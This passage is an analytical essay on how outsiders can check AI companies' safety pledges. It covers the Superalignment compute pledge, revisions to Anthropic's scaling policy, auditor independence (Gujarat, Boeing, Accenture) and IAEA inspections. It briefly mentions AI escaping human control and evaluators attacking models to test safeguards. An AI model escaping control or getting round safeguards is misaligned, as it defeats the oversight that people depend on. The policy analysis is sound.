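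A company's silence is more worrying when companies that keep the promise usually publish proof of it. Suppose 60 out of 100 companies have a programme for detecting insider threats, but only one in ten of those mentions it in public. Then 54 silent companies have a programme and 40 don't, so a silent company has a 57% chance of having one, barely below the 60% for all companies. If nine in ten mentioned their programmes, only 6 of the 46 silent companies would have one, or 13%.

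By this reasoning, the score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is more worrying than the score for security, even though it was higher. It averaged 34%, and eight companies scored zero. A reward scheme attracts no reports unless outsiders know about it, so a company that doesn't advertise one probably doesn't have much of one.

Some companies may also have scored zero because a promise hardly applied to them. Several signatories do little model development of their own, so they have few weights to protect. On watermarking, by contrast, 14 companies got full scores for marking AI-made sound and images, but only eight made models that produce any. The others got full scores because they had nothing to mark. A separate "does not apply" answer would have made both scores easier to interpret.

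The points that companies did get deserve some doubt too, because the evidence is their own account. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its messaging services prevents the detection of child abuse. Vague promises are also easy to keep. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, reported that the reward schemes of Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but left out important problems, such as tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

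Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, listing what they did about each part. This would be a small burden on the companies, and after that date failure to report would count against them. On security, a company could confirm that it has an insider-threat programme without describing how it works. At least one company had already publicly satisfied each of the three security questions, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

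### Grades from expert panels

A panel of experts can judge how safely a company behaves overall instead of checking each promise. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

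None of the nine got better than a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where a C is 2 and a B is 3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute's summary also gives grades by area:

| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
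| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |

"Existential safety" means a company's plans for preventing AI from escaping human control or causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The reviewers did not think any company had an adequate plan. Companies did best at information sharing, which is also the area outsiders can most easily observe.

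The experts could consider things that a list of yes-or-no questions would miss, such as whether a company's lobbying fits its public statements. But their grades are harder to check, because each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator and the institute published only the averages. A company that disagrees with its C can read the evidence and recommendations, but it can't recalculate the grade. The index also measures how safe the experts think a company's practices are, not whether it kept its pledges, so a company that promised almost nothing would fail even if it kept its word.

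*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the promises themselves. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. In December 2025 they published ratings of the 12 safety frameworks that companies had issued since the Seoul summit. They drew up 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance, covering how a company finds, measures and reduces risks and decides who is responsible. For each of the 780 scores, they gave their reasons, quotations from the framework and advice on how to improve.

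Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers accept that a young industry will compare poorly with one that has had decades to learn from its accidents, so they also calculated what a framework would score if it matched the best score on each criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in risk governance, where the median was 20% and matching the best scores would give 75%. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit, though many other industries have had internal auditors for decades.

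Many of the faults Stelling and colleagues criticise would stop a checker at the second step, splitting the text into claims that could be false. Many companies write that they "may consider" a serious measure such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". A company can keep such a promise by briefly considering a pause and then carrying on. Thresholds often depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable", which give a checker nothing to measure. It is often unclear who makes the final decision, so a checker wouldn't know whose records to ask for. These faults matter more now that California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them for violating it.

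Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic 80% because it published evidence that it had done most of what it promised in 2023. The experts gave it a C+ because they think its practices as a whole fall well short of what the danger requires. Stelling and colleagues gave it 34% because its framework commits it to much less than an airline or a nuclear plant would have to accept. All three results can be right because they measure different things, so readers who see one of them in a headline need to know what it measures.

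### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would give this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where "compute" means computing power. The pledge seems suited to checking because it gives a number, a purpose and a period.

Less than a year later, OpenAI dissolved the team. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to 20%. Its share of the company's quarterly computing budgets was far smaller than promised, and when its researchers asked for extra chips between budgets, managers routinely refused. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes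 been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible readings. To see how far apart they are, suppose that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 (an invented figure). The team's allowance would have been:

| Reading | Chips in each of the first three years | Chips in the fourth year |
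| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1% at first, and the bulk at the end | 1,000 | 17,000 |

If the team had 1,000 chips in its first year, OpenAI was far behind under the first two readings of the pledge and exactly on schedule under the third. A checker would have had to wait until the summer of 2027 to declare a breach under every reading.

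The base of the percentage is uncertain too. "Secured to date" might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The phrase also fixes the amount at 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023, so the promised share of its total computing power would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the original 20% would be 2% of the total. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, an investigation by *The New Yorker* found that the team had received 1–2% of the company's computing power. That could be a small fraction of what OpenAI had promised or nearly all of it, depending on how fast the company had grown. Kahn's report is more useful here because its sources compared the team's share with what OpenAI had secured as of July 2023.

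Then the purpose of the pledge changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that in the summer of 2024, after the team had gone, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed a pledge to spend at least 20% of the company's computing resources on safety measures. This version could require far more chips than the original, because it isn't limited to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But it covers any work that OpenAI classes as safety, which might include the filters on its commercial products, so OpenAI could keep this promise without devoting any computing power to the research it announced in 2023.

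OpenAI probably broke its promise as most people understood it. The third reading is strained, and a company that planned to provide most of the chips in the fourth year would be unlikely to dissolve the team in the first. But nobody could have shown this from the public record. The evidence came from people who spoke anonymously because they were afraid of losing their jobs or their shares.

With better wording, OpenAI's own records would have shown whether it kept the pledge. It could have promised, for example, that the Superalignment team would use at least a stated number of chip-hours by 30 June 2024, and that the company would publish the total every quarter. Computing clusters already record chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Even a company that wanted to keep the total secret could have specified how it interpreted the pledge and had an auditor report only whether it was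 kept.

### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained more precise promises than most, and at first this precision made it possible to identify a missed deadline. The 2023 version required the company to test its models every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round three days late, along with a few other lapses that it judged to pose minimal risk. The same announcement introduced a new version of the policy that extended the interval to six months, because Anthropic thought rushing would make the tests worse.

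The policy rests on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic described the safeguards for its existing models (ASL-2) and for the next level of risk (ASL-3). It thought any definition of the later levels would soon be out of date, so in version 1.0 of the policy it wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". A checker can readily test this promise by seeing whether Anthropic has published a definition of ASL-4 by the day it first treats a model as ASL-3.

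When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the policy then in force did not define ASL-4 as the company had promised. Obsolete asked Anthropic about this for its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did set out which abilities would call for ASL-4 safeguards. Obsolete countered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model is getting close to a threshold, which the new policy did not include. Anthropic had therefore done part of what it promised under the 2023 wording and had nothing left to do under the 2025 wording.

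It is harder to judge whether Anthropic changed the promise "quietly". Its web page lists every version of the policy. The summary of version 2.1, from March 2025, mentions a new general commitment to re-evaluate the thresholds whenever the company moves to stricter safeguards, but not the promise that this commitment replaced. Readers could find the old promise only in a marked-up comparison of the two texts, which the page links to. So Anthropic disclosed the change, but in a place where few people except determined checkers would look. The spokesperson also pointed out that the board has to approve any change, after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable.

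The new wording is much harder to check. Anyone with a browser can see whether a company has published a definition, but a company can keep a promise to re-evaluate its thresholds by meeting in private, leaving them unchanged and publishing nothing new. A checker who compares two versions of a pledge should look in particular for a promise to produce something that has become a promise to think about it.

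A checker should compare versions of a policy most carefully just before a company has to follow a rule, because that is when the company has the most to gain from loosening it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month that Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only insiders working for a state. Anthropic recorded the change openly and called it a minor revision, and it may well have been a reasonable correction.

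### Anthropic's promise to pause

An early summary, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, describes the policy's best-known promise, which was to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company's ability to build them outran its ability to make them safe. The promise was still in the policy in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

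Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the strictest safeguards are in the second group. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this arrangement. The company will try to follow its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Otherwise, it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

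Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory study was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic expected. Finally, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards. RAND, an American research institute, had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

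The main argument in the policy itself is that if Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then be less safe than if Anthropic had carried on. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet. It also says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it chose to change the policy openly instead.

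The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many of the company's critics consider this a broken promise, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy might change as the company learned more, but never that it depended on what other companies did. The commenter argued that if the policy had always been conditional, Anthropic could have written that down. The AI Safety Index calls on Anthropic to restore the promise. It also reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped similar pledges, which one reviewer described as a "moving goalpost".

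Anthropic's argument about competition may be correct, but the company could have made the same argument in 2023, when it already had rivals and made the promise anyway. The argument is a reason to think the promise was unwise, but it doesn't show that people were wrong to rely on it. Critics, for their part, have not shown that Anthropic reached a point where the old policy required a pause and then failed to pause. The public evidence best supports the view that Anthropic withdrew the promise before it required a pause. For someone who was counting on the promise, the result is much the same as if Anthropic had broken it. They should give less weight to any pledge that the company can rewrite by itself, however open it is about doing so.

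Some parts of the new policy are easy to check. Anthropic promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and anyone can see whether the reports appear on time. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress on them. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, a goal it then replaced with more detailed ones for those projects. Launching a project is a modest achievement, since the project may never improve anything, and outsiders must rely on Anthropic's own account of how the work is going.

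Careful readers have already improved the text. One threshold in version 3.0 concerned AI that doubles the rate of AI progress, and some readers noticed that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or progress itself. These differ because twice as much effort does not usually produce twice as much progress. Anthropic clarified within six weeks that it meant progress. But under the current wording, a model crosses this threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has. Outsiders can ask whether the company made that determination, but they will struggle to show that it should have.

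The promise that depends on other companies is the hardest to check. To show that Anthropic had broken it, a checker would need evidence about what Anthropic did, what its rivals did, and how confident Anthropic could reasonably have been about its rivals' actions. If every developer promises to hold back only when it is sure that the others are holding back, none of them has to go first. Such promises could still work if someone all the companies trusted could confirm that each was holding back, because the condition would then be met for all of them at once. The companies could not get that assurance from what they publish about themselves.

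## Choosing a checker who is free to report bad news

A checker with inside access can learn far more than someone who reads only public documents, but the principal then has to trust the checker as well as the agent. That trust is safest when the checker loses nothing by reporting a breach.

Suppose the camp director offers to save the parents some trouble by hiring the laboratory. The laboratory makes a profit of $30 on each swab and expects ten more orders this summer. If it reports peanut, the director will probably take those orders elsewhere, so an honest report costs the laboratory R = $300. A false "clean" costs it nothing unless someone finds out. The parents can arrange back-checks, which are second, independent measurements of a sample of the checker's own findings. If b is the chance of a back-check on any one swab, and K is what the laboratory loses when a back-check exposes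 a false result, a laboratory that cares only about money will tell the truth if

R ≤ b·K

With back-checks on one swab in five, K has to be at least $1,500.

The parents can change these numbers through four choices. The first is who selects the laboratory. If the parents do, a positive result no longer loses it the next order. The second is who pays, because a director who holds the money can delay or dispute the fee. The third is whether the laboratory does other business with the camp. If it also earns $1,000 a year from testing the camp's drinking water, R rises to $1,300 and K has to be at least $6,500. The fourth is who checks the laboratory's work. If nobody does, b is zero and no penalty will help.

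### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these choices comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution board. An outside auditor measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains. Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

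- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
- Independent engineers back-checked about a fifth of the audits by returning to the plant and repeating the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was almost useless. Auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the plant was releasing. For particulates (soot and dust), they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit when the true figure was 59%. Out of 100 plants, auditors would have passed about 93, of which at least 52 were breaking the law. Knowing that a plant had passed would therefore lower a regulator's estimate of the chance of a breach only from 59% to about 56%.

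Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. So the old system's false reports can't have come only from dishonest or incompetent firms.

The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the board once it received accurate readings. This matters because honest reports don't reduce pollution unless someone acts on them.

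The experiment can't show which of the four changes had an effect, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. The later start of accuracy pay is only weak evidence of its effect, since by then auditors had also had a year to learn how strict the back-checks were. Testing every combination of the four changes would have taken 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few to measure much. The condition above also suggests that the changes could partly replace one another. Random assignment and central payment reduce R, back-checks raise b, and accuracy pay raises K, so adding back-checks might help a lot where plants choose their auditors and much less where auditors are assigned by lottery. Any system should still keep some back-checks, because a lottery wouldn't stop a plant from offering its auditor a bribe.

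So someone who copies only the cheapest part of the package can't count on the same result. Gujarat itself adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

### Boeing employees who checked for the regulator

Auditing a chimney takes standard equipment and a few days. But some technologies are so complicated that hardly anyone outside the manufacturer understands them, so a regulator may ask the manufacturer's own engineers to check them.

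The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, has delegated work in this way for decades. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do everything itself. Delegation can also improve the quality of the checks, because an engineer who has spent years on a flight control system can notice a fault that a visiting official would miss, early enough to change the design. American airlines built up an excellent safety record under this arrangement.

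For a long time, the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers, who answered to the agency. In 2009, Boeing adopted a system under which it selected and managed them. They were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for its new 737 MAX airliner, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

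The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

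These engineers had all the expertise anyone could want. Their R was a career at Boeing, and no audit fee comes close to that.

Delegation was only part of the failure. Boeing gave the FAA's own staff an incomplete picture of MCAS, so they might have missed the danger even if they had kept more of the work. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and should continue. Congress kept it too, but a law passed that December required the FAA to approve each company employee chosen to act on its behalf, and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. That seems a sensible compromise, because the regulator can still use the company's knowledge but the company no longer has full control over who does these jobs.

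### Accenture inside Anthropic

AI companies have chosen their own outside checkers. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator, an outside checker who works inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses, test safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

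Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments, but that the work is too urgent to wait, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports.

The fee is probably not the main problem. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be a small fraction of Accenture's revenue, which is around $70 billion a year. A small nonprofit that depended on one AI company's fees would be much easier to frighten.

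The other business between the two companies is more worrying. In December 2025 they formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Earlier in 2026, Accenture forecast that its work with AI partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI would more than double within a year, according to El Financiero's *Anthropic no se fía de su propia IA* (2026). If Accenture's evaluators found that a new Claude model was too dangerous to release, their colleagues could lose a great deal of business, even if Anthropic took the news well.

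On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter sets three minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, but nothing public suggests that it fails the others.

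| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Boeing before 2020 | Accenture at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects the checker? | The plant | A lottery | Boeing | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | Boeing | Anthropic |
| What other ties do they have? | Hope of repeat work | None from the assignment | Employment | A joint sales business |
| Who checks the checker? | The board, rarely | Back-check teams | The FAA | No outside body yet |

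On all four questions, Accenture's position is closer to the old system in Gujarat than to the new one. Its evaluators may still report their findings accurately. Faculty's staff may care about their professional reputation, and Accenture has far more to lose from a public scandal than a typical auditor in Gujarat did. But an outsider who reads a favourable report from Accenture can't tell whether the model is safe or the evaluators were reluctant to say otherwise.

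Anthropic has since brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field, and they are a weaker reason to expect bias than a joint business. Still, METR should disclose them in its reports. If METR and Accenture examine some of the same models, each can partly check the other's findings.

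OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They are more independent than a sales partner would be, but OpenAI still chose them.

### Paying evaluators from a common pool

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, so that no assessor depends on the company it is examining. It cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while also consulting for it. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. A common fund would have taken the audit fee out of Enron's control but not the fees for other work, so such a fund has to come with a ban on assessors doing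 other business with the companies they assess.

Who spends the money matters even more. If each company can pick its assessor and send the bill to the fund, an assessor that wants work will still try to please the companies. The fund has to assign the assessors, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and its managers have to be independent of the companies that pay into it. If the fund is voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can stop contributing. A government could prevent this with a compulsory levy based on something like computing power or revenue.

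### Registering and licensing evaluators

California has started to regulate AI auditors. Under two laws signed in September 2026, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register by January 2029, though a later order from the governor brought some deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes the rules on independence. Auditors may not take on an audit if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assess their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible at the company for the matter being audited in the previous 12 months. They must also keep their reports and evidence for ten years, which would help anyone checking them later.

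The laws don't require any company to be audited. They also cover only audits of compliance with state law, so they might not cover an evaluation under the White House accord.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further, with two levels of checking that amuseonx describes in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. This second check would close the gap in the accord that lets a company pass by setting itself an easy task.

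Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods faster than a government could rewrite its rules, and that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier that proved unreliable. The threat of losing a licence makes K large. But developers would still hire their own verifiers, so competition could also reward whichever licensed firm was easiest to satisfy. Because catastrophes are rare, a careless verifier might approve frameworks for years before anything went wrong, so the government would need back-checks to find out sooner.

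Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced AI models. A public agency can't lose a client by reporting bad news, but it has political superiors and would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

The bill is not close to becoming law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. OpenAI supports its audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems, and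 would override only weaker state laws. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

### AVERI's assurance levels

Even a fully independent auditor may have seen very little. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed a scale to show how much confidence an audit can support. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* defines the scale's four AI Assurance Levels.

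At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited access, much as outside testers already do. At level 2, they need more confidential information and look more closely at how the company works. The higher levels move towards continuous verification. At level 4, the evidence has to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors, which would make it strong enough to support a treaty between rival states. Nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit of an AI company. The paper treats level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

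A higher level means a higher detection rate d in the earlier formulas. The scale would make it much easier to compare two companies that both say they "passed an audit". But it works only if auditors apply it honestly, since a friendly auditor could call a shallow inspection level 2. AVERI's paper lists independence as a separate requirement, and readers need to know both the audit's level and how independent the auditor was.

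### Too few qualified checkers

The strictest rules on independence would exclude many of the people who know most about advanced AI, because they learned it at the companies. Some still hold shares in a former employer that they can't yet sell. Outside the companies, much of the expertise is in a handful of small nonprofits, which CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes as still getting established. Money alone won't quickly fix the shortage of independent experts. If each of the accord's six signatories spent as much as Anthropic expects to, together they would provide $1.2 billion a year, far more than the existing evaluators could spend well.

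Requiring companies to use a licensed verifier before there are enough verifiers could also delay new models needlessly, which would hurt new companies most. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, review the supply of verifiers every year.

Someone choosing a checker might prefer an expert with ties to the company over an independent beginner. Suppose the beginner finds 20% of serious flaws and reports all of them, while the expert finds 80% and reports half of those. The expert then reports 40% of all serious flaws, twice as many as the beginner.

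This calculation assumes that the expert is equally candid about every flaw, but the expert probably isn't. Reporting a minor flaw carries little risk for the expert and may make the audit look thorough, while reporting one that would stop a release could end the relationship. If the expert reported 90% of minor flaws but only 10% of those that would stop a release, the principal would learn of 72% of the minor flaws and 8% of the serious ones. Boeing's representatives could have been conscientious about thousands of routine items and still have kept quiet about MCAS.

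The principal can get more from both kinds of checker by dividing the work between them. Company engineers and commercially connected firms can build the tests and run most of them. Independent evaluators can choose some of the tests, watch a random sample and repeat others from the raw data. This takes far fewer independent people than having them do every evaluation. In Gujarat, the back-check teams revisited only about a fifth of the audits. The independent evaluators should work first on decisions that could stop a release, because that is where a checker with commercial ties has the most reason to stay quiet.

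A company can do this without waiting for Congress. The independent board committee that each signatory has promised, rather than management, could choose the auditor. It could sign a fixed-term contract that nobody can end because of a finding, and bar the auditor from selling the company anything else. The committee could also rule out renewal, so that the auditor doesn't soften its last reports in the hope of a new contract. But training a replacement every few years is expensive while experts are scarce, so for now a second evaluator with the right to repeat any test may be the better safeguard.

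## Inspecting what has not been declared

Even an independent checker can reach the wrong conclusion if the agent decides what there is to check. Suppose the camp kitchen recorded each of the 200 deliveries it took over the summer. Ten of the records are faulty because they show food with nuts in it. A parent who picks 30 records at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The first record has a 190/200 chance of being sound. If it is, the second has a 189/199 chance, and so on. Multiplying all 30 fractions gives a 19% chance that the whole sample is sound.

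If the director removes the ten faulty records before handing over the folder, the parent won't find one even by reading all 190 that remain. Nothing in the folder looks wrong, because every record in it is genuine. A clean sample should make the parent much less suspicious if it comes from the full set, but not at all if the director has removed the faulty records, and the parent usually can't tell which is the case.

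To find deliveries missing from the folder, the parent has to start with evidence from outside it, such as the suppliers' own invoices. If the parent draws 30 of the suppliers' 200 invoices at random and looks for each delivery in the camp's folder, the chance of finding at least one missing is again 81%. Financial auditors test in both directions for this reason. They trace entries in the accounts to outside evidence to check whether the entries are true, and outside evidence to the accounts to check whether anything is missing. But if a cook buys peanut oil with cash and there is no invoice, the parent has to look in cupboards that the director never mentioned.

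### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it to check that none is missing. In the 1970s and 1980s the inspectors spent nearly all their time at declared sites. Their agreements allowed them to look beyond those sites, but they assessed each facility separately and rarely asked what else a country might have.

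Iraq had joined the treaty, but in the 1980s it secretly spent more than $3 billion on a nuclear weapons programme. Garry Dillon and Jacques Baute, who successively led the IAEA's Iraq team, describe the programme in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*. Iraq was building two undeclared plants that together could have made about 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb. It did most of the development work at Tuwaitha, a research centre it had declared.

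The inspectors' measurements of Iraq's declared material were sound. When they returned to Tuwaitha in May 1991, after the Gulf War, the enriched uranium fuel for its research reactors appeared intact. The IAEA's *Arms Control & Verification* (1997) explains that Iraq had broken its agreement by using secret plants rather than taking declared material. According to the Washington Institute, an American research organisation, inspectors eventually found nuclear activity at about thirty sites, but Iraq had declared nuclear material only at Tuwaitha.

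Inspectors found the rest because the United Nations Security Council, after Iraq's defeat, gave them access to any place and any person at any time. Iraq first declared that it had nothing relevant, and then listed only what inspectors already knew about. Overhead images from other governments led the inspectors to an army barracks where Iraq was hiding enrichment equipment. Iraqi officials obstructed them. After the IAEA's director general visited, Iraq admitted to enriching uranium but still denied that it wanted a bomb.

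In September 1991, acting on a tip-off, the inspectors arrived unannounced at buildings in central Baghdad and found trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials seized the papers and returned them early the next morning with some missing. But Dillon and Baute recount that several inspectors had hidden documents on themselves. One of those documents identified the plant where Iraq intended to develop and produce nuclear weapons.

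Even with unlimited access, the inspectors didn't learn where Iraq had developed its centrifuges, or how far it had got in designing a bomb, until August 1995. That month Hussein Kamel, the minister who had run the programme, fled to Jordan, and Iraq hurriedly produced a cache of documents that it said Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm. The right to go anywhere mainly helps inspectors who have some idea where to look. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general at the time, said that the agency couldn't scour the territory of every member of the treaty "in a blind search".

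The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in May 1997 and that each country can choose to adopt. It widened access in three ways:

- Countries have to declare more, including research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, even where there is no nuclear material.
- Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with a day's notice, or two hours' if they are already there.
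- They can swab surfaces for tiny traces of uranium or plutonium, which are hard to clean away completely, and can ask to do this at places the country has not declared.

With these rights, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have entered the buildings where Iraq was developing its enrichment methods. The two secret plants would have escaped inspection for longer, because someone would first have had to notice them, but the broader declarations and outside intelligence make such plants more likely to be noticed. According to the IAEA, when a country accepts both the protocol and the older agreement, the agency can draw conclusions about undeclared activity as well as about whether declared material is still there.

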